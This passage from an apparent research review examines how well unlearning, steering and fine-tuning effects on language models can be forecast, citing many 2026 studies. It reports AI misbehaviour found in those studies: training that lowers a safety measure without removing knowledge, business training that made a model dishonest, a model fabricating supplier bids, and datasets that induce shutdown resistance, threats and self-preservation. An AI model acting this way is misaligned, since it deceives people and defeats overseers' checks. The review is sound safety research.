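An item with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4 gets 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to remove. The score is relative, so an item equally similar to both circuits gets 0.5 whether it resembles them closely or hardly at all.

Easy items relied more on edges in the early and middle layers, while hard items relied more on edges close to the output. For example, one edge between early layers appeared in 46.6% of the circuits for easy items and 22.6% of those for hard items.

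To test the score, Cheng and colleagues used questions about invented authors and replaced the standard set of items to forget with items that scored as easy or hard. They measured efficacy as 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Averaged over four unlearning methods, efficacy was 57.8 for the standard set, 43.7 for the hard set and 61.1 for the easy set. Every method did worse on the hard set than on the standard set, by 10.2 to 18.3 points. The easy set raised efficacy by only 0.3 to 7.0 points. On film recommendation data, hard sets lowered efficacy by about 20 points.

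These are differences between whole sets. Cheng and colleagues report neither a correlation between an item's score and how well unlearning removed that item, nor a test of how well the score ranks items held out from the search for the reference circuits. We therefore don't know how often the score would correctly pick which of two new items is harder to unlearn.

They also compared their difficulty score with one based on how much an item's probability shifts after a small change to the model's weights. The correlation between the two was −0.27, so the scores tend slightly to rank items in opposite orders. At least one of them must therefore have a correlation of about 0.6 or lower with the true difficulty.

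The score also needs unlearning runs before it can make its first prediction, so it saves work only if the team reuses it, as with the propagation forecast for steering. But it has no reported error rate for new items.

### Forecasting whether knowledge will return

A model may stop giving an answer but still compute much of what it needs to produce it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this remaining computation predicts that the knowledge will return after further training. They examined 398 published models in which other researchers had used eight unlearning methods to target facts about invented authors.

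Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to an author without containing the name. It considers only questions on which the unlearned model does not produce the name, and takes the activations h from a range of middle to late layers. It then computes

z = W · Norm(J h)

The matrix J estimates how the later layers will transform h, much as the propagation map does in steering forecasts. The model's output step, W, turns the result into a score for every token. The author's name counts as accessible if part of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any examined position.

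The share of accessible names is then placed on a scale between two reference models:

J-Access = (A − A_gold) / (A_original − A_gold)

A is the share in the unlearned model, A_original the share before unlearning, and A_gold the share in a model never trained on the authors. With shares of 40%, 50% and 10%, the score is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75. The median over the 398 models was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from its original share to that of a model that never learned the facts.

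Song and colleagues gave some of these models the same further training, then tested them on facts that this training did not include. They counted a fact as returned if the model's answer recovered at least half of its original overlap with the correct answer. They subtracted the return rate of the model that had never been trained on the authors from each model's rate, so that lucky guesses and new learning would not count as recovery.

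Models in which names were more accessible, as measured by J-Access, tended to recover more of the unlearned knowledge, and sooner. J-Access had a Spearman correlation of +0.35 with the rate of return and −0.70 with the number of training steps until the model's average probability for the correct answers reached half its original level. If both quantities are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 means that in a random pair of models, the one with the higher J-Access score would recover more about 62% of the time. Among models unlearned with the same method, the correlation with the rate of return averaged 0.45, and a version of J-Access that looked for words from the answers as well as names reached 0.71.

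However, among models that passed the usual test of forgetting, it was only +0.18, or about 56% of pairs. These are the models that matter, because a developer would hardly consider releasing the others. Much of the apparent skill may come from separating poorly unlearned models from better ones, which the usual test already does to some extent.

The number of steps needed to relearn the knowledge is easier to predict, but slow recovery does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that had learned the rules of an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned without some of them. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. Relearning the lowest-level rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

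J-Access hardly predicts which individual facts will return. Song and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a fact that returns has a higher score than one that doesn't, where guessing gives 0.5. The version of J-Access they had fixed in advance scored 0.504. The best predictor they tried, the probability the unlearned model still gave to the answer, scored 0.582. They suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts instead of deleting each one. The state of that route would then affect how much returns overall, while traces of a single fact would be of little use in predicting whether that fact returns. A team could use J-Access to compare models, but not to certify that a particular dangerous fact will never return.

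### Training a model to score well on the forecast

If a low J-Access score is associated with less recovery, a developer might train a model to lower the score. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning objective. They also tracked a score from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which estimates how deeply a model has lost the knowledge, but does so without reading words from its activations. The table shows the results as they increased the penalty's weight.

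| Penalty weight | J-Access | Depth of deletion (higher is deeper) | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The score improved and recovery got worse, while the depth of deletion barely changed.

J-Access forecasts recovery because both depend on how much knowledge is left. But the score also depends on how much of that knowledge the matrix J can make visible. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is k × v, where k is the knowledge left and v is the visible share. Models that weren't trained to lower the score may have similar values of v, so a lower score usually means a lower k. If training penalizes the score, reducing either factor lowers the penalty, and training will favor whichever is easier to change. With k fixed at 0.8, lowering v from 0.84 to 0.69 reduces the score from 0.67 to 0.55 without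 removing any knowledge.

This explains why recovery did not fall, but not why it rose. The penalty may have competed with the unlearning objective, which would also fit the drop in the models' general usefulness from 0.53 to 0.47, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

Other models in the same study show that the recovery test can detect real deletion. Two sets of models with deep deletion had J-Access scores of 0.09 and 0.05, and only 2.5% and 0% of their facts returned. Models made with the same two methods but with shallow deletion scored 0.62 and 0.59, and 80.0% and 69.5% of their facts returned. Among these models, which were not trained on the score, those with low scores recovered few facts.

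A team that wants to rely on the measure therefore has to keep it out of training. Picking the best-scoring of many unlearned models also optimizes for the measure, though more weakly. A second measure not used in training or selection can reveal the problem, as the depth score did here.

### From invented authors to dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmless material. The evidence for forecasting recovery comes entirely from tests on invented authors, and the evidence for the circuit-guided score comes from tests on invented authors and film recommendations. Krishnan and colleagues used invented biographies and general knowledge, in which real people appear mainly as authors of books. Su and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues used Wikipedia, and Zhao and colleagues used images. Only Lang and colleagues studied a dangerous capability, and they measured what unlearning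 had removed without trying to predict it. None of these studies gives an error rate for a forecast about dangerous knowledge.

The methods may not carry over easily from invented authors to harmful abilities. J-Access needs a reference model trained without the target knowledge to define its zero point. Researchers can train one for an invented author because they know which texts to leave out. But Lang and colleagues argue that harmful abilities often come from a diffuse combination of training signals, so retraining on a cleaned dataset would not reliably remove them. J-Access also needs a short list of words to look for, and there is no such list for skill at reconnaissance.

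Dangerous knowledge can also be closely tied to useful knowledge. The method that cut Llama's accuracy on cyberattack questions to 16.81% also cut its accuracy on ordinary computer science from 57.19% to 30.17%, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 62.19% to 59.84%. A forecast of collateral damage based on distant Wikipedia topics would draw on few examples of subjects this closely related.

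Model size adds another uncertainty because most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, according to the 2025 survey. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the larger models stopped answering questions but kept more of the underlying information. If that trend continues, forecasts fitted to small models would be too optimistic about large ones.

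## Forecasting fine-tuning from the model's internal representations

The flattery team could fine-tune its model on examples of honest feedback instead of steering it. Before training, the team would want to know whether fine-tuning will also stop the model from reporting unfinished work as done.

### Where a trained disposition stopped transferring

The obvious forecast is that training a model on examples of good behavior improves its behavior in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Training on invented documents about misbehaving AI systems made models misbehave more, and training on documents about well-behaved ones made them misbehave less. In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using a model about the size of its o4-mini, and tested how broadly the effect generalized.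 Midtraining is a stage between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant.

OpenAI made three versions of the model. It trained one on 230,000 documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI system chooses the well-behaved option. It trained another on 230,000 documents in which the AI system chooses the harmful option, and did not train the third on either set. It then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

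The three versions scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. The gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found, with about 75% of answers aligned after good documents and 60% after bad ones. The gap was even smaller on questions drawn from a safety textbook, which resemble the documents a little less.

On seven chat tests, including one for deception in real ChatGPT conversations, the differences mostly disappeared. The versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five. The version trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible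 coding tasks.

A forecast based on the documents' content would therefore have been accurate only near the training data. On the chat tests it would sometimes have predicted a change in the wrong direction, because the model trained on bad documents was at least as well aligned as the model trained on none. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic in the model, which could help it learn good behavior later. OpenAI did only one run of each kind and used only one type of document, so other midtraining data may transfer further.

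### A matrix of 49 trained and 66 measured values

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between many more behaviors. They took 211 rules from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and reduced them to 66 values. One value is giving honest feedback on creative work even when the user is emotionally invested, which is close to the flattery team's goal. Another is explaining limitations and gaps instead of silently giving partial help.

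The experiments left out rules for which a model would refuse to show the opposite behavior, such as the rule against helping with biological weapons. The results therefore don't cover some of the behaviors for which a wrong forecast would be most dangerous.

They trained four base models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion, on one value at a time. They used two training methods:

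- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that follow the value. Each value had 5,000 examples.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the one that follows the value more likely relative to the other. Each value had 4,000 pairs, but public datasets contained enough pairs for only 49 of the values.

To measure the effects, they wrote scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a user demands a yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, although the advice online is contradictory. A language model graded how well each response followed each value. The tested model's adherence to a value is its average grade, from 0 to 1, over all scenarios involving that value.

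If a is the adherence to a value before training on some other value and a′ the adherence afterwards, the generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

Suppose training on honest feedback raises adherence to explaining limitations from 0.6 to 0.8. The score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because training achieved half of the possible improvement. If adherence falls to 0.3, the score is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, because the model lost half of its original adherence. Changes of the same size can get scores of different sizes. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 scores −0.33, while the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. This matters little for rankings, since the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the plain difference a′ − a in the matrix that Liu and colleagues checked.

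Each combination of model and training method gives a matrix with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 measured values. Training on a value raised adherence to that value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the combination. For the smaller Qwen model with DPO, the average was 0.33, and the side effects on other values had an average size of 0.18, more than half that of the intended effect. The worst side effect was −0.79.

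### Five ways to represent a value

To forecast the matrix, Liu and colleagues turned each value into a vector and computed the cosine between each pair of vectors. They predicted that training on a value would most strengthen the values whose vectors were closest to its own. They compared five kinds of vectors.

| Representation | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Description | A separate text model turns the one-sentence description of the value into a vector |
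| Example texts | The same text model does this for answers that follow the value and answers that oppose it, and the researcher averages the differences |
| Weight difference | The researcher fine-tunes the model once on the following answers and once on the opposing ones, then subtracts the weights |
| Persona vector | The researcher computes the difference-of-means vector from steering, using the following and the opposing answers |
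| Gradient | The researcher computes which change in activations would most favor the following answer over the opposing one, and averages this over the examples |

For each value, the base model wrote up to 1,000 example answers under instructions to follow the value and up to 1,000 under instructions to oppose it. All of the vectors can be computed without the actual training data.

Descriptions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.05 with the measured scores. The best activation-based methods, persona vectors and gradients, reached about 0.45. If forecasts and measured scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means the forecast would put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time.

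As with steering, a symmetric measure can't predict asymmetric effects perfectly. Liu and colleagues estimate that the correlation can reach at most about 0.89. They calculated this limit by averaging the effect of A on B with the effect of B on A for each pair, then correlating the averaged matrix with the original.

The limit of 0.89 is high partly because the average contains the original effect, so the two must correlate to some extent. If mirrored effects (A on B and B on A) have the same spread and a correlation of r, the limit is √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.71 even when r is zero. A limit of 0.89 corresponds to an r of only about 0.58, so training on A often does something different to B than training on B does to A. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 is so far below the limit that asymmetry can't be the main reason for the errors.

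Liu's *may research note* describes an earlier pilot on nine rules, in which predictions from persona vectors had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual effects of training. Training a different model on the same rules gave predictions with a correlation of about 0.63, and training the same model on another random split of the data gave about 0.8. Noise in the training runs was therefore not the main obstacle to prediction in the pilot either.

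When Liu and colleagues computed the vectors from the actual training data (the DPO pairs) instead of the generic examples, persona vectors improved slightly, within the margin of error, and gradients became clearly worse. The researchers suggest this is because the generic examples contrast the value with its opposite more sharply. However, generic examples give the same forecast for every dataset that teaches the value, even if the datasets teach it in different ways.

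The measured effects depend on how the training is done. Matrices from different models trained with the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, while matrices from different methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69. The two methods also used different data, so either the method or the data could explain the lower correlations. A developer could have forecast the effects for one of these models much better by copying another model's results than by comparing persona vectors. But a developer can copy results only for values that somebody has already trained and measured, and can compute a persona vector for a new value.

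### Forecasts without any vectors

Liu and colleagues' comparison lacks a simple baseline, the average effect of other training runs on the measured value. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) show why this baseline matters. They fine-tuned each of three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effect on the other traits in a set of 24, which included sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking. The table shows their results alongside those of Liu and colleagues.

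| Forecast of the effect on other behaviors | Study | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of descriptions | Liu and colleagues | 0.05 |
| Best activation-based similarity | Liu and colleagues | 0.45 |
| Same training method in another model | Liu and colleagues | 0.87–0.94 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | Hunter and colleagues | 0.34 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | Hunter and colleagues | 0.58 |
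| System prompt that asks for the trait | Hunter and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Same fine-tuning in other models | Hunter and colleagues | 0.71 |

The two studies used different behaviors and scales, so 0.45 and 0.58 are not directly comparable. But the average effect of training on other traits is a strong baseline, given that it contains no information about the trait being trained. Fine-tuning seems to change a model in similar ways whatever the data are about. In Qwen3.5 9B, these average changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the finished model and its base model, so many kinds of fine-tuning may undo part of the model's earlier post-training. After training, this model on average refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user.

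It is unclear how much persona vectors would add to this baseline. A forecaster could combine the two, using the average to predict changes common to all training runs and the vectors to predict changes specific to a value.

The system prompt requires no training either. The team would tell the original model to give honest feedback, then measure how honestly it reports unfinished work. This directly tests a different intervention, so the team has to generate and grade answers. Replacing the instruction with eight examples worked about as well for the Qwen base model (0.67) but poorly for the finished Qwen model (0.16).

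Hunter and colleagues also found side effects that would be hard to guess from a description of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models comply more with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on claims of sentience increased self-preservation. The effect of training one behavior on a second behavior had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect for supervised fine-tuning, though 0.56 for reinforcement learning. A team therefore can't reliably identify the harmless-looking datasets that make a model power-hungry by training a power-hungry model and checking what else changed.

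### Training on several values at once

Developers usually train on many values together, and testing every combination would be impractical. Liu and colleagues tested whether persona vectors can be used to identify combinations that a model will follow robustly. They define the coherence of a set of values as the average cosine between pairs of their persona vectors, so three values with pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 have a coherence of 0.3.

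They chose 64 sets of six values, spread evenly from low to high coherence, and trained the smaller Qwen model on each set with DPO. They then put an answer that violated the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. They measured how often a model that followed its values when asked directly still followed them after this.

Coherence had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with this robustness. When Liu and colleagues computed coherence from descriptions, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant. Two other measures of robustness gave higher correlations for persona vectors, 0.58 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues sampled evenly from the whole range, so they included more extreme sets than a random choice would, which makes a correlation easier to find. The measure is likely to be less useful to a developer choosing between sets with similar coherence.

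Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to group 266 values into four families, using a model for which they had not measured any training effects. They then checked whether training on values from the same family had similar effects in the other models. The similarity was 2.61 standard deviations above that of random groups, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two existing classifications. A team could therefore roughly estimate the effects of training on a new value from those of other values in its family.

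### Simulating a training run

The vectors discussed so far represent a value in general. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead represent a particular dataset and use that representation to imitate the effect of training. Their method has three steps.

1. The untrained model processes each training example, and the researchers record the activation at the last token in every layer.
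2. They average these activations over the dataset, which gives one vector per layer, h_f.
3. They put the test questions to the untrained model while adding αh_f to its activations. The behavior it then shows is the forecast for the trained model.

This method steers the model with a vector made from training data. If the activations contain traces of what the model would learn from the dataset, adding their average should produce the same behavior as training.

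The researchers tested the forecasting method on a difficult kind of data. For example, they had a model that was told to love pandas continue lists of numbers, then removed anything that pointed to pandas. Fine-tuning another model on such data can still make it prefer pandas, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning on harmless instructions and computer code would make a model answer harmful requests more often.

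The table shows results for Qwen3 14B as the percentage of answers that named the preferred item or were unsafe. The last two columns give the error, in percentage points, for the method and for a forecaster that always predicts no change.

| Behavior and data | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Forecast | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 16.6 |
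| Preference for New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| Preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| Preference for the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Unsafe answers, instructions on safety topics | 40.75 | 41.85 | 47.25 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Unsafe answers, other instructions | 40.75 | 44.85 | 52.10 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.75 | 47.85 | 45.05 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
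| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.75 | 45.40 | 44.85 | 0.6 | 4.7 |

Wang and colleagues' table does not support their claim that the method is reliable. The average error for the four preferences is 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change. For unsafe answers it is 4.0 points, compared with 4.2. The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good, but a developer who saw only the forecasts could not have known that these were accurate and that the one for Reagan was 76 points too low. For another model, Qwen2.5 32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the outcome was 63.4%.

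The choice of α explains part of this. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and kept the result that, according to their appendix, expressed the behavior most strongly while the text stayed coherent. Picking the strength that best matched the trained model would have made the forecast worthless, but they apparently didn't do that, since for the instructions without safety topics they kept 52.10% at α = 2 although 46.90% at α = 1 was closer to the outcome. However, a strength of zero reproduces the untrained model, so the maximum over this range can never be lower than the untrained rate. The method therefore could not have predicted the fall for New York City from any data.

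The same rule makes the method's record on predicting the direction of change look better than it is. The method predicted an increase in all eight cases and was right in seven, but always guessing an increase would have given the same score. For Reagan, strengths of about 3 and above produced garbled text, so the forecast could not get close to 98%.

The hidden preference in the data may also hardly matter for New York City, since fine-tuning on ordinary data without that preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern that could explain only a small part of this drop. Preferences that started out stronger fluctuated more during fine-tuning on neutral data, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. For a preference that starts at 76%, the steeper of the two trends adds only about 6 points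 of typical fluctuation, compared with a fall of more than 70 points here.

The better evidence for the method is that, for all four preferences, it predicted a noticeable change from the data with the hidden preference and none from the ordinary data. A keyword search and a language model that read the examples found nothing. However, Wang and colleagues counted a change as noticeable only above a threshold that varied between models and tasks. They don't give the threshold's values, so it is hard to judge how many false alarms another developer would get.

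The method may be worth using to flag datasets that deserve a closer look. It took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, and four examples from the Reagan dataset raised the predicted preference from 9.4% to 15.6%. However, every example in that dataset carried the preference, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed datasets to be harder. The developer also has to know what to ask, since discovering a preference for New York requires a question about favorite cities.

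### Comparing the dataset with the model's own answers

The average activation over a dataset reflects everything in it, including its topic and format, even if the model already writes that way. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a more specific comparison in the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. The original model first answers each training prompt. The researcher subtracts the activations for this answer from those for the dataset's answer, then measures how far the difference points along a trait's persona vector.

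Suppose the activations average (1, 1) over the model's own answers and (2, 3) over the answers in the dataset, a difference of (1, 2). If the vector for honesty is (0.6, 0.8), the projection of the difference onto it is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. If the vector for warmth is (0.8, −0.6), the projection is −0.4. We would therefore forecast that training will strengthen honesty more than warmth. If the dataset contained only answers the model would have given anyway, the difference and every projection would be about zero, but h_f could still be large.

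Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, tested such forecasts on 265 values. For DPO, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They also tried gradients and a text model that never sees the trained model's activations. They ranked the values by average projection and compared that ranking with the ranking by measured change.

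Most correlations were positive, and activations gave the most consistent results. Activations worked better for DPO, while the text model worked better for supervised fine-tuning. The methods failed on some training runs, and Sun and colleagues call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

One reason for caution is that many of the values change together with the model's general tendency to refuse. A forecaster that correctly predicts that refusals will increase gets much of the ranking right without any other information about the values. As with the side effects of steering, there are therefore far fewer independent tests than there are values. Sun and colleagues' method sometimes, but not always, did better than refusal alone could explain.

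The method also ranks changes without predicting their size. Three datasets with bad advice on finance, medicine and sports had nearly the same direction in the space of values, and the models trained on them ended up with similar values. But the ranking didn't show that these models would become overtly misaligned, which is what a safety team most needs to know.

Sun and colleagues got similar forecasts from 1% of a dataset, so screening needs little compute. This result also suggests that the method detects what is common throughout the data. A few dozen harmful examples among thousands would hardly change the average, although they might still affect the model.

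Some similar-looking predictors only work after the model has been fine-tuned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data and found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts whether a model will misbehave broadly. A developer could use this feature to check a model after training, but not to decide whether to train it.

### What activations add to a description

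Activations give better forecasts than descriptions partly because they are recorded from examples. A description of honest feedback doesn't show what such feedback looks like or what else usually comes with it. When Liu and colleagues gave their text model example answers instead of descriptions, its forecasts improved substantially but remained worse than those from activations. A team without access to a model's activations could therefore use example answers to do much better than the 0.05 for descriptions.

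Activations help more when the text reveals little. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on buggy code, which weakened some values related to safety. The text model could not predict this from what looked like ordinary programming tasks, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. Before fine-tuning, Olmo's activations apparently already linked such code to other bad behavior.

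These associations seem to be largely the same in different models. The similarities between Liu and colleagues' persona vectors had an average correlation of 0.84 across their combinations of model and training method. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. A vector from before fine-tuning is therefore probably still meaningful afterwards, which helps a forecaster. These findings also suggest that the vectors mostly reflect what models learn from similar text, so they would reveal less about the peculiarities of one model.

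The model must also be able to produce both the behavior and its opposite. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found traits for which the usual procedure gave no usable vector, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead. The flattery team would need answers in which its model correctly reports that a task is unfinished and others in which it falsely reports that the task is done. The team can instruct the model to write both, but a false report written on instruction may not produce the same activations as one the model writes without being told to.

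## Forecasts by researchers and by language models

A person or a language model can read a training dataset and predict its effects without looking at any activations. A good prediction would have helped Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7, which it trained partly to improve the model's business skills and to make it harder for adversarial agents to exploit. In the 2026 system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and that it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

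The connection between business training and dishonesty is easy to see in hindsight, because a model that learns to bargain may also learn to bluff. To predict it, a forecaster would have had to pick out dishonesty from everything else that business training might change.

Leaving the training out made Opus 4.8 less successful than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not show the misaligned behaviors of Opus 4.7, but it earned less because it fell for scams more often and negotiated less well. Anthropic's release announcement also reports substantially less misaligned behavior in Opus 4.8 overall, although the two versions probably differ in other ways too. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 later set a record in the simulation, with an average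 final balance of $11,182, while fabricating supplier bids.

### Picking a side effect from a list

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and language models foresee the side effects of fine-tuning. Their collection, DSSE-1, contains 6,575 small datasets. Each has about 150 prompts with answers, and fine-tuning the small model Qwen3 1.7B on it makes at least one of eight behaviors more frequent. The behaviors include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

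Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick which of the eight listed behaviors each dataset would cause. They excluded four people who got an obvious example wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets cause several of the eight behaviors, so they counted any behavior that a dataset causes as a correct answer. With this scoring, a random choice would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% on the same datasets.

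The model learned less from reading the data than its 86% score suggests. In 57% of trials, it named the behavior Ye and colleagues had selected the dataset for. In most of the other trials it answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67% of the datasets in the study. Giving that answer every time, without reading the data, would therefore have scored 67%. The researchers scored 63%, which is no better, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

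The model's other answers did no better. Out of 100 trials, it would name the intended behavior in 57 and something else in 43, and 29 of those 43 answers would be correct, which is also 67%.

Ye and colleagues believe that resistance to shutdown is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with the test questions, which it often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals before fine-tuning. If they are right, the effect would depend little on what any one dataset contains and would resemble the changes that Hunter and colleagues found after many kinds of fine-tuning.

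The original scoring, which counts only the intended behavior, is therefore better evidence of skill. By this measure, the model was right in 57% of trials and the researchers in 21%, while a random choice would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers were more accurate when they said they were more confident, but they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

These numbers don't directly apply to a developer's own data. Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, which makes their test harder than ordinary practice. But the readers had some help, because they knew that every dataset had an effect and chose from a short list. In a separate test without the list, Claude Opus 4.8 named four possible side effects for each dataset in the collection, and for 19% of them, none of the four matched the intended behavior.

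### Effects that hold in only one model

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the intended behavior became more frequent in all five. This share was higher when the effect was easier to predict. It was 84% for datasets whose effect language models had picked correctly from the list, and 53% for those where all three models asked had picked wrongly.

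Some of the unpredictable effects may depend on peculiarities of Qwen3 1.7B, which nobody could infer from the text of a dataset. Others may be partly noise. Ye and colleagues kept datasets when they measured an increase in the behavior after training on them, and they report that some effects disappear when they repeat the training. Nobody could predict an increase that happened by chance, and it would not carry over to another model.

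Both explanations limit what anyone can predict by reading the data. They also suggest that the effects readers miss are less likely to be ones that any model would learn from the data, but this is of little help to a team about to train one particular model.

### Forecasting whether a failure will emerge

Developers usually don't know whether a dataset has any harmful side effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasters can predict one. The forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and gives the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will make the failure more frequent.

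Chen and colleagues found the true answers by fine-tuning 17 models on datasets of 1,000 examples and measuring 16 types of failure. Some datasets showed one flaw in one field, such as finance answers that make precise predictions without admitting any doubt. Others were harmless, or were ordinary training data with bad examples mixed in. For each type of failure, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, before and after training. Every question had one misaligned option.

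A failure counted as having emerged if the models chose this option significantly more often after training, and if the increase was also larger than

τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on six harmless datasets. They set K separately for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless runs would exceed the threshold. If harmless training raised the rate by 0.4 percentage points on average, with σ = 0.3 and K = 2, the threshold would be an increase of 1 percentage point.

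The final test covered 426 combinations of failure, model and dataset. It used the five most capable models and nine datasets, all of which the researchers had held out when fitting their forecaster. The failure emerged in 95 cases, or 22%. The table shows each forecaster's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked the cases; guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecaster | What it knows about earlier training runs | AUROC |
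|---|---|---|
| The model to be trained, asked about itself | Nothing | 0.45 |
| Leading language models | Nothing | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on such questions | Outcomes for other models and datasets | 0.68 |
| Base rate of the failure | How often it emerged in earlier runs | 0.71 |
| Leading language models, with a table of results | What the same data did to weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
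| Combined forecaster | Base rate, with weights fitted to earlier runs | 0.80 |

The leading language models read 100 examples from the dataset and a description of the failure, but even the best did worse than a forecast based on the base rate, which ignores the dataset. Showing three of them how weaker models behaved after the same training raised their scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of that gain came from the first weaker model in the table.

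The combined forecaster uses four numbers. One language model samples the dataset and writes a short report on its flaws, and another rates how coherently the data pushes towards each type of failure. The forecaster uses the rating for the failure in question, γ, and the highest rating for any failure, B. It adds the base rate, α, and how often the untrained model already chooses the misaligned option, b. A logistic regression fitted to earlier runs combines them:

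log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

All four are measured in standard deviations from their averages. A case with average values for all four has log-odds of −1.97, or a probability of 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation higher, the probability is 48%, and if α is too, it is 71%. B and γ are nearly the same number in most cases, and the forecast is just as good without γ, so the minus sign before γ doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure makes it less likely.

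The weights show that the forecaster mostly estimates how harmful a dataset is in general. Reading the data helped it compare datasets for a given type of failure, raising the AUROC from 0.70 without the ratings to about 0.80 with them. But it did not help the forecaster tell which failures a given dataset would cause. The AUROC for that task was 0.84 with or without the ratings, because some failures emerge more often than others regardless of the data.

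Chen and colleagues tested their forecaster on new models and new datasets, but on the same 16 types of failure they had used to fit it. A behavior that nobody has measured has no known base rate, which seriously limits the forecaster's use for new behaviors. When they removed the base rate and refitted the forecaster, its AUROC fell to 0.66, about the same as that of the best language model given no earlier results.

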